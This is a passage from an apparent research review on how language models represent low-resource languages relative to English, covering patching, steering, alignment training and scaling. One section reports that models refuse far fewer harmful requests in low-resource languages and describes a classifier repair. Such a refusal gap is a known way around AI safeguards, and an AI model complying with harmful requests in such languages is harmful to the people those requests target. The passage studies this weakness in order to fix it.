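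The copied state might contain only an answer letter, such as "B", rather than the meaning of the question. As a control, the researchers copied the state from an unrelated English question with the same correct letter. In Italian, 148 reading questions met their conditions. At layer 14, copying the second-to-last token's state from the matching question corrected 68.9% of them. For 41.2%, the matching question worked and the control did not. The remaining corrections could have come from the letter alone.

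This is good evidence that Llama's later layers could have answered many of these Italian questions if they had received a better hidden state, but weaker evidence that the original state failed because it was poorly aligned with English. The copied state comes from near the end of a run that had already processed the passage, question and options, and that led to the right answer, so it may contain partial work towards the answer, such as which sentence of the passage matters. The control rules out information about the answer's letter but doesn't rule out this partial work.

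Another control could copy the hidden state from an Italian paraphrase of the same question that the model answers correctly. If this state corrected as many answers as the English one, the benefit would come from processing the question successfully rather than from similarity to English. Copying states from failed English runs would also help, because these states would be English-like but should not contain a correct solution.

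The experiment covered only languages that Llama officially supports, including Thai and Hindi, none of which is low-resource. The most comparable result for a low-resource language is Qian and Scherrer's small improvement in translation from Kashmiri. A model that has barely learned a language may gain less from a single copied state if it must also use the poorly represented words around that state.

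### Adding features from English

*Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, from August 2026, tests whether models fail in some languages because useful features are too weakly active. The researchers collected problems that Gemma 2 9B or Qwen2.5 7B solved in English but not in a target language, such as Korean. They used a sparse autoencoder at layer 20 to find the most active feature at each token of the model's written solutions. They then looked for features that were the most active at some token in the correct English solutions but never in the failed Korean ones. They dropped the most frequent half of these features, which they expected to reflect general writing patterns, and the rarest tenth.

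For each remaining feature, they calculated how much more active it was in correct English solutions than in correct Korean ones. They then added a multiple of these differences to the hidden state at every token the model wrote in Korean. These are some of the results, with accuracy in percent:

| Model and test | Language | English accuracy | Before | After | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
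| Gemma 2 9B, MATH500 | Thai | 56.9 | 48.2 | 49.2 | 11% |
| Gemma 2 9B, MATH500 | Korean | 56.9 | 49.2 | 52.4 | 42% |
| Gemma 2 9B, MATH500 | Vietnamese | 56.9 | 48.2 | 51.8 | 41% |
| Gemma 2 9B, MGSM | Swahili | 89.6 | 75.6 | 79.2 | 26% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MGSM | Swahili | 95.2 | 15.2 | 19.6 | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, psychology questions | Swahili | 57.3 | 8.3 | 10.3 | 4% |

MGSM contains school maths problems, and MATH500 contains harder ones. The paper's headline figure, that the method closes 25 to 33% of the gap, comes from Gemma's averages on these two tests. Swahili is the only clearly low-resource language in the main experiments, and the method helped least where Swahili was furthest behind. On the psychology questions, which have ten options, Gemma's accuracy in Swahili rose only to about chance.

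The number of problems is also small. The MATH500 gains amount to 3, 10 and 11 more correct answers out of 311 in Thai, Korean and Vietnamese. The experimenters selected the features using the benchmarks' own problems and answers, which may have favoured the method.

The controls give mixed support. Adding random features lowered accuracy slightly in Thai and by 2.4 points in Korean, but in Vietnamese it raised accuracy to 52.3%, slightly more than the selected features did. Subtracting the selected features instead of adding them lowered accuracy in all three languages.

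The researchers also suppressed the selected features while Gemma solved the problems in English. Accuracy fell by 6.7 points with the features chosen for Korean, compared with 1.8 points for random features. For Thai, the drops were 2.9 and 1.7 points. The evidence that the selected features matter is therefore strongest for Korean.

The model could also have gained accuracy by switching to English, but there was little sign of this. The share of text in the target language, measured with an automatic language detector, changed by less than 1.5 percentage points in 37 of 40 settings. The largest exception came from a variant that used Spanish instead of English as the source. On MATH500, this variant closed 54% of the gap between Vietnamese and Spanish, but the share of Vietnamese text fell from 99.0% to 89.7%.

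Most of the selected features seem to represent something the languages share. Of the 28 features chosen for Korean, 25, including those for quantity and equality, also responded to Korean text. Their peak activations were typically lower in Korean, which fits the idea that the concepts are present but weak.

The experiment does not show that better alignment raised accuracy, because the experimenters did not measure alignment before and after the intervention. They added the same vector for every problem in a language, so it could only strengthen something general, such as a tendency to work through the steps, and not supply the meaning of a particular Korean word. Adding one vector to all the Korean hidden states at a layer would also leave their CKA with English unchanged at that layer, so by that measure accuracy improved without any change in alignment there.

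Features selected for one language also helped in others. On MGSM, features chosen for Korean raised Gemma's accuracy in Bengali from 75.6% to 78.8%, and those chosen for Bengali raised it to 81.2%. This suggests that part of the benefit is a general improvement in how the model writes out solutions, and part is specific to the language.

### Training a model to align its languages

Nakai, Chikkala and colleagues (2025), in *TRepLiNa*, trained for alignment directly. They used Aya-23 8B and four languages of India that were not among its 23 training languages: Bhili, Gondi, Mundari and Santali. The model learned to translate the first three into Hindi and Santali into English, from about 20,000 sentence pairs each. The training minimised

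$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda\,(1 - \text{CKA}) + \mu\,L_{\text{anchor}}$$

The second term rewards similarity between the two languages' hidden states at layer 15. The third keeps the Hindi or English states close to their original values, so that training mostly moves the low-resource language's states. The scores below combine BLEU (60%) with chrF (40%), which is chrF++ without the word matches.

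| Translation | No training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Anchor only | Alignment and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhili to Hindi | 4.75 | 48.01 | 48.02 | 47.96 |
| Gondi to Hindi | 4.39 | 36.25 | 36.18 | 36.26 |
| Mundari to Hindi | 3.54 | 33.36 | 33.45 | 34.24 |
| Santali to English | 1.38 | 32.14 | 32.28 | 33.02 |

The full method scored 0.88 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning in Mundari and Santali, 0.01 higher in Gondi, and 0.05 lower in Bhili. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences had already added 30 to 43 points, so almost all of the improvement over the untrained model came from learning to translate.

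Even the small gains are uncertain. Nakai and colleagues chose layer 15 after trying different layers on Mundari and Santali, the two languages that later improved. They also picked the best stage of training using the same development sentences on which they report scores. They suggest that Bhili did not benefit because it is closely related to Hindi, and that aligning languages too strongly can erase useful differences between them. In early trials, a much stronger alignment term made translations worse.

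The alignment term may also have rewarded something other than cross-lingual alignment. To compute CKA, Nakai and colleagues cut the two sentences to the same number of tokens and compared them position by position. The fifth token of a Santali sentence need not mean the same as the fifth token of its English translation, especially since the tokenizer splits Santali into more pieces. They also processed one sentence pair at a time, and CKA is inflated when there are far fewer tokens than dimensions. They do not report whether the two languages' sentences matched better after training.

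The small effect is weak evidence against alignment as a cause, because ordinary fine-tuning on translations may have already aligned the languages and left little for the extra term to improve. A better control would apply the same term to mismatched sentences. Measuring retrieval on new sentences after each kind of training would then show whether alignment had changed and whether translation improved along with it.

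### When a model makes a distinction but does not act on it

A model can also represent a distinction in a low-resource language but fail to act on it. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) studied why models refuse fewer harmful requests in these languages in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. Averaged over three models, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 87.9% in ten high-resource languages to 43.9% in six low-resource ones. The models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they still treated the two kinds of request differently to some extent.

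Aziz and colleagues used hidden states for high-resource languages to calculate the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. They then scored requests in every language by their position along that direction. For most languages, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one was above 0.85. Even the lowest results for low-resource languages were far above the chance level of 0.5. The hidden states therefore still distinguished harmful from harmless requests, although the models often failed to act on the distinction.

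The paper's title is too strong, because the representation was also weaker in low-resource languages, where harmful requests scored lower on average. Suppose that in English, harmful requests score about 5, harmless ones score about 1, and the model refuses above 4. If both scores are 2 points lower in another language, the two kinds of request are just as far apart, but the model refuses neither. This would be displacement, and a lower threshold for that language would fix it. Real scores also overlap, so no threshold can separate the two kinds of request completely.

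Aziz and colleagues tried such a repair. They trained a small classifier to recognise harmful requests from the hidden states, adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language, and used it to decide when to strengthen the signal for harmfulness. The gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests widened from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points. The existing representation could therefore support much better behaviour with very little new text.

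Poor recognition did not cause all of the remaining failures. In one of the three models, the classifier had correctly identified about two thirds of the harmful requests that the model still did not refuse. Strengthening the signal was not enough for these requests, so something later in the model's computation must also have contributed.

### Cause, symptom or one bottleneck among several

The patching results are the best evidence that alignment is a cause, because they show that an English hidden state can correct a wrong answer for reasons beyond the answer letter it encodes. But methods that make low-resource languages more like English inside the model have so far not closed much of the performance gap, as they should if weak alignment were the main cause. Sin and colleagues, for example, greatly increased feature activation in Malayalam, but accuracy barely rose. Such results do not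 rule out a large effect, because none of these interventions clearly improved the match in meaning between sentences.

Some of the best evidence that alignment can be a symptom comes from models that each learned a single language. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* compared 36 pairs of such models, all trained on the same amount of text, and found that CKA tended to be higher for pairs that predicted text better, with a rank correlation of −0.43 between CKA and prediction error. The models in a pair share no parameters, so their similarity cannot have helped either of them. Alignment can therefore accompany quality without causing it, and the same may be true within a multilingual model.

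Weak alignment can be a symptom of scarce data and still harm performance itself. Too little Swahili text could cause weak alignment, which then prevents the later layers from using what they learned in English. The practical question is whether better alignment would help without more Swahili text. It would not if weak alignment were only a symptom, but the patching and refusal results are evidence against that, since both show models doing better with abilities they already had.

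The idea of several bottlenecks explains more of the evidence. Suppose a model has to understand a question, solve it and write the answer, and each step succeeds independently. If understanding succeeds 60% of the time, solving 90% and writing 30%, the overall success rate is

$$0.6 \times 0.9 \times 0.3 = 16\%$$

Raising understanding to 90% would increase the overall rate from 16% to 24%, a gain of 8 points. If writing succeeded 90% of the time, the same improvement in understanding would raise it from 49% to 73%, a gain of 24 points. The effect of better alignment would then depend on the task and the language. It could be large for Italian multiple-choice questions, where the model writes only a letter, and small for questions that need a long answer in Swahili. Bafna and colleagues found that models often fail to translate a correct internal answer, which is consistent with this explanation.

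The results in *DEPART* also suggest that the main bottleneck varies between models. On reasoning tests, the effect of tokenizer fertility differed by about 6 points between models, so splitting words into many pieces hurt some models much more than others, a difference hidden by averaging over all the models.

This account is also the hardest to refute, because any small effect can be blamed on another bottleneck. But it can be tested, because it predicts that repairing two steps together should help more than the sum of the separate gains. In the example, raising both understanding and writing to 90% adds 57 points, while raising only understanding adds 8 and raising only writing adds 32. None of these studies tested such a combination in a low-resource language.

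## Whether larger models and more data close the gap

If weak alignment comes from scarce text, scale might fix it without any special effort. Scale can mean more parameters, more training text in total, or more text in the language concerned. Suppose Swahili makes up 0.01% of a training set of 10 trillion tokens, or one billion tokens. Adding 10 trillion tokens of English doubles the total but leaves the amount of Swahili unchanged and halves its share. Training a model with ten times as many parameters on the original text changes neither the total nor the amount of Swahili. Newer models usually have more of all three, so comparing them with older ones seldom shows which increase mattered.

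### More parameters and more shared features

The best-known evidence that size helps is in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model does. According to the full paper, published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the researchers took paragraphs on many topics, along with French and Chinese translations written by Claude. For each version, they listed every feature active anywhere in the paragraph, then computed the feature overlap between languages at each layer. They used pairs of unrelated paragraphs as the baseline.

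The improvement was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the pairs without a common script, so the larger model seems to depend less on shared spelling. The experiment included no low-resource language, so it doesn't show that a larger model would improve as much in Amharic, for example. Chinese text is plentiful and gives a larger model many examples to learn from, but in a language with little text, a larger model may not learn much more than a smaller one.

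The comparison doesn't isolate the number of parameters either. Anthropic doesn't give the size of the two models, which may also have been trained on different text. Each model also needs its own dictionary of features, so a better dictionary for Haiku could account for some of the increase. And "more than twice" could mean a rise from 5% to 11% or from 30% to 65%.

Tests within the Gemma 3 family suggest that the basic pattern of feature overlap between languages doesn't require a large model. Karne found the same pattern for English, Russian and Serbian in the versions with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Some weaknesses also persist across model sizes. Meyer and Buys found that languages with less text had more crowding in the final layer in all nine of their models, which had 1 to 12 billion parameters.

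Differences between model families can be much larger. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, models of similar size shared 4–6% of their features across six languages in the Llama family and 87–96% in the Gemma family. Crowded hidden states or differences between the dictionaries may explain part of that gap. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) found barely more sharing between English and Mandarin in GPT-2 than between shuffled pairs, but found more in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. GPT-2 is much smaller, but it was also trained mostly on English text, and the paper concludes that sharing between such distant languages depends heavily on training.

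### Larger models and language-specific subspaces

Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about model size. They tested Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 32 billion. They used questions from Belebele in 122 languages, a knowledge test (mMMLU) in 15 and a common-sense test (mHellaSwag) in 10.

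For each multiple-choice question, Lim and colleagues used the logit lens to compare the probability of the answer options in the question's language with that of their English translations. In the middle layers of the two smaller Gemma models and the smallest Qwen, the English options were more probable. In the largest Gemma, the options in the question's language were more probable from layer 22 onwards. They also drew two-dimensional maps of the hidden states for 50 translated questions. Most languages mixed together between layers 18 and 38 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, but in the largest Gemma they overlapped only partly, between layers 14 and 26, and then formed tighter clusters.

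They conclude that larger models work more in subspaces belonging to individual languages, and that this makes it harder to use knowledge learned in other languages. They measured this transfer as the share of questions a model answered correctly in one language that it also answered correctly in another. The table gives the correlation across languages between transfer and Qwen2.5's internal preference for words in the question's language over English ones. A negative number means that less knowledge transfers to languages where this preference is stronger.

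| Qwen2.5 model | Belebele | mMMLU | mHellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| 7B | −0.1 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| 32B | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.9 |

Lim and colleagues suggest that the link weakens with size because larger models can store and retrieve knowledge separately in each language. On Belebele the link disappears as models grow, but on mHellaSwag, with only ten languages, it is as strong in the largest model as in the smallest.

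Tokenization may contribute to these correlations. The lens received the earlier tokens of each answer option before predicting the next one, and the scores were normalised for length. Once a model has the first byte of an Amharic letter, the next bytes are easier to predict. Splitting words into many pieces could therefore raise the native option's score in precisely the languages that a model handles badly.

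Transfer rates also depend on accuracy. The smallest Qwen model answered an average of 51.7% of the Belebele questions correctly and had a transfer rate of 59.9%. Its transfer rate would still be about 52% if success in one language were unrelated to success in another. A more accurate model would have a higher rate even if it shared nothing across languages, so raw transfer rates cannot show whether larger models share more.

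The two findings about size can both be true. Suppose the concept of water gives the English word a logit of 2 and the Swahili word a logit of 1 in both a small and a large model. If the large model also has a stronger signal for Swahili, which adds 2 to the Swahili word's logit, the lens will show English in the small model and Swahili in the large one, even though the shared concept is equally strong in both. Feature overlap could even be higher in the large model if it shares more of its other features across languages.

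Steering experiments give some support to this reading. Lim and colleagues pushed models towards English by adding to their hidden states the average difference between English and another language. This made the smallest Gemma more accurate and more consistent with its English answers. It helped larger models less, and on mMMLU and mHellaSwag it appeared to make the largest Qwen more consistent with its English answers but less accurate. Distance from English is therefore not necessarily what limits a large model's accuracy.

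The results for Yoruba are more discouraging. Its hidden states stayed apart from those of the other languages throughout the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, and Lim and colleagues report that even larger models could not access knowledge from other languages in Yoruba. On Belebele, however, the languages that gained most from steering had low accuracy and used Latin script, so a simple correction can still help somewhat in languages that a model handles badly.

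### More training text in total

Llama 1 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are almost the same size, but Meta trained the first on about one trillion tokens and the second on about 15 trillion. Kargaran and colleagues found that retrieval scores against English were clearly higher in the newer model, particularly for high-resource languages. Medium- and low-resource languages also improved but remained behind. Meta also changed the mix of text and quadrupled the vocabulary between the two models, so the increase in training text may not explain all of the improvement.

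Comparing saved versions of one model from different points in its training would be cleaner, but *When Meanings Meet* (2026) points out that developers of the best multilingual models release few of them. Leino and Tiedemann (2026) therefore trained their own models for *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*. The four models have 1.4 billion parameters and were trained on 200 billion tokens, 80% English and 20% Finnish.

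After only 5,000 of about 95,000 training steps, similarity between the two languages had begun to rise, with a bump in the middle layers. The number of neurons that respond mainly to one language fell quickly at first, then grew for the rest of training. A model can thus gain language-specific neurons while its languages remain well aligned. This is another reason not to interpret language-specific activity in larger or better-trained models as a loss of shared meaning.

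The English and Finnish training data for these models grew in fixed proportions. If a developer adds only English data, the model may learn a richer set of concepts but get no new evidence about which words in a low-resource language express them. Harrasse and colleagues' small models formed shared features even when 90% of their training text was English, but each of the other languages still had tens of millions of tokens.

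### The same amount of text in every language

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* directly varies the amount of training text in a language. It uses the Goldfish models, each trained on a single language, and compares those trained on 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 MB of text for nine languages, including English, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic. The models' developers adjusted these amounts because the same number of bytes carries different amounts of information in different languages.

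Average CKA across the 36 language pairs rose with each increase in training text. The models trained on the two smaller amounts of text had 39 million parameters, and those trained on the two larger amounts had 125 million, so the step from 10 to 100 MB increased both text and model size. CKA also rose in the other two steps, where only the amount of text changed.

The study tested four low-resource languages at 1,000 MB only, pairing each with English. These are the CKA scores in the middle layer:

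| Language | True translations | Shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Tagalog | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Swahili | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Uzbek | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Amharic | 0.81 | 0.41 |

In the last layer, true translations scored 0.39 to 0.58 higher than shuffled pairs in these languages, compared with 0.62 for French and 0.59 for Chinese. Most of these languages therefore come close to the alignment of well-resourced languages when a model is given as much text in them as in English. Nothing about Swahili itself seems to prevent a model from representing its sentences much like English ones.

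The weak alignment of such languages in multilingual models must then come largely from the training conditions. Scarce text is the most obvious possible cause, but each Goldfish model also has its own tokenizer and uses all its parameters for one language. In a multilingual model, Swahili usually shares parameters with other languages and relies on a tokenizer built mostly for them. The experiment removes all these disadvantages at once, so it cannot show how much each one matters.

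Even with equal amounts of text per language, some language pairs have more similar representations than others. CKA was 0.82 for English and German but 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. Difference in syntax was the best single predictor of CKA across the 36 pairs, with a rank correlation of −0.64.

English text in the training data may also have biased the low-resource results. In the nine main languages, at most 0.1% of the sampled lines were English, or about 1 MB out of 1,000, but in Swahili the share was 1.54%. That would be roughly 15 MB, more than the entire training text of the smallest models in the study. This English text could account for some of the similarity between the English and Swahili models, though Uzbek scored nearly as high with a share of only 0.18%.

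The separate models use different directions despite their high CKA. The study showed this by patching hidden states from the English model into models of five other well-resourced languages. The task was to name a country's capital, and the copied state came from a prompt about a different country. The patch made that other country's capital more likely in 66 to 85% of cases when the state was suitably rotated first, and in fewer than half without the rotation. The experiment doesn't show how much text a multilingual model needs before its languages use the same directions.

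Many languages also have less than 1,000 MB of text available. Wolof and Ewe each have fewer than 100 million characters (roughly 100 MB) in the web corpus that Meyer and Buys used. The Goldfish results are a reason to collect more text, but they don't help developers who have already used all the text available in a language.

### Whether translated text works better

A developer who can't obtain much more text might choose more useful text. Translations placed next to each other seem ideal because they show directly which sentences correspond. Leino and Tiedemann tested this by training their four models with parallel text as 0%, 1%, 2% and 5% of the tokens. At least 5% of each model's text came from the same collections of translated sentences, which kept the subject matter similar.

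After training, the models were almost equally well aligned, regardless of how much parallel text their training data included. One measure compared the hidden states of 20,000 translation pairs, allowing for any linear map between the languages. It peaked at about 0.7 in every model, far above the scores for shuffled pairs and for an untrained model. Of 132,096 neurons, 50,716 responded about equally to both languages in the model trained without parallel text, compared with 50,696 in the model trained with the most. Parallel text slightly reduced the number of neurons that responded mainly to Finnish, from 4,666 to about 4,500.

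Leino and Tiedemann also found that translations had higher cosine similarity than random pairs even in the untrained model. This is probably because names and other shared tokens appear in both versions. Comparing true pairs with shuffled ones therefore doesn't remove every effect of shared spelling. An untrained model is a useful second baseline, particularly for low-resource languages in Latin script.

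Parallel text may have helped early in training. A language vector was used to make the models continue English stories in Finnish, and another model rated how well the continuations fitted. During the first 20,000 steps, the switch to Finnish lowered the ratings least in the model trained with 5% parallel text and most in the model trained with none, but this advantage then faded.

That early phase may matter most for low-resource languages. At about two million tokens per step, 20,000 steps amount to about 40 billion tokens, of which about 8 billion were Finnish. Many low-resource languages have far less text than that, so parallel text might still be helping in those languages when training ends. The Finnish result shows that translations add little when both languages have billions of tokens, but not whether they would help a language with 50 million. Leino and Tiedemann also point out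 that ordinary web text may contain translations, which would have helped the model trained without added parallel text.

### Gaps that persist while every language improves

A gap between two languages can widen in percentage points while the weaker language catches up in relative terms. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) give an example with models above 100 billion parameters in *OmnilingualGAIA2*. Their benchmark tests AI agents on tasks in simulated phone apps such as email and calendar. They machine-translated it from English into ten languages, including Hindi, Turkish and Indonesian, and tested four sizes of Qwen3.5. Three of these are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token.

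The table gives the share of tasks solved in one attempt. The English and other-language averages follow from the overall averages and gaps that Caciolai and colleagues report.

| Total parameters | Used per token | English | Ten other languages | Gap in points | Others relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion | 3 billion | 17.9% | 9.8% | 8.1 | 55% |
| 122 billion | 10 billion | 19.7% | 12.2% | 7.5 | 62% |
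| 27 billion | 27 billion | 27.6% | 17.2% | 10.4 | 62% |
| 397 billion | 17 billion | 31.6% | 18.9% | 12.7 | 60% |

The gap between English and the other languages was far from closed in the 397-billion-parameter model, but how it compares with the gap in the 35-billion-parameter model depends on the measure. In percentage points, it grew by more than half. In relative terms, it narrowed, as the success rate in the other languages rose from 55% to 60% of the English rate. The odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) were about twice as high in English in both models.

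Faulty translations probably account for a little of the widening. Caciolai and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate that such faults made 6.4% of the task-language combinations unsolvable. A broken task lowers a model's score only if the model could otherwise have solved it, so stronger models lose more points. If the broken tasks were of average difficulty, the loss would be about 1 point for the 35-billion-parameter model and 2 points for the largest.

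None of these ten languages is low-resource, and task success doesn't measure alignment. Uppadhyay and colleagues included models of up to 122 billion parameters, but their main results compare languages within each model and don't show whether alignment improves with size.

For languages with very little text, the broadest recent comparison measures grammar. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested whether models give a higher probability to a correct sentence than to one with an agreement error, such as a plural verb after a singular subject. Guessing would score 50%. They grouped 101 languages by their number of tokens in Common Crawl. These are results for four models before any training to follow instructions:

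| Model | Up to 10 million | 10 million to 1 billion | 1 to 100 billion | Over 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyAya 3.35B | 62.1% | 74.1% | 88.0% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0% | 82.9% | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.7% | 86.6% | 96.8% | 98.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.6% | 88.2% | 97.8% | 98.9% |

The gap between the best-resourced languages and the second group, which includes Welsh and Gujarati, shrinks from 23.5 points in the smallest model to 10.7 in the largest. For the languages with the least text, it shrinks only from 35.5 to 30.3. The best-resourced languages have almost no room left to improve, so even this small reduction may overstate how much the others are catching up.

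The models come from different developers and differ in training text as well as size. Qwen3 30B, for example, scored 63.3% in the lowest group, less than the much smaller Llama. Scores in that group also vary widely between languages, with a standard deviation of about 20 points, and the group includes extinct languages such as Gothic. Still, the pattern is consistent with larger models making better use of a modest amount of text but being able to do little with almost none.

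Training a model to follow instructions can undo some of the progress. In Gemma 3 27B, it lowered accuracy by 5.0 points in the languages with the least text and 3.5 points in those with the most. These drops erased 30% and 7% of the model's advantage over guessing, respectively. Chen and Jumelet found that larger versions of Gemma 3 lose less accuracy from this training, but that size helps low-resource languages least.
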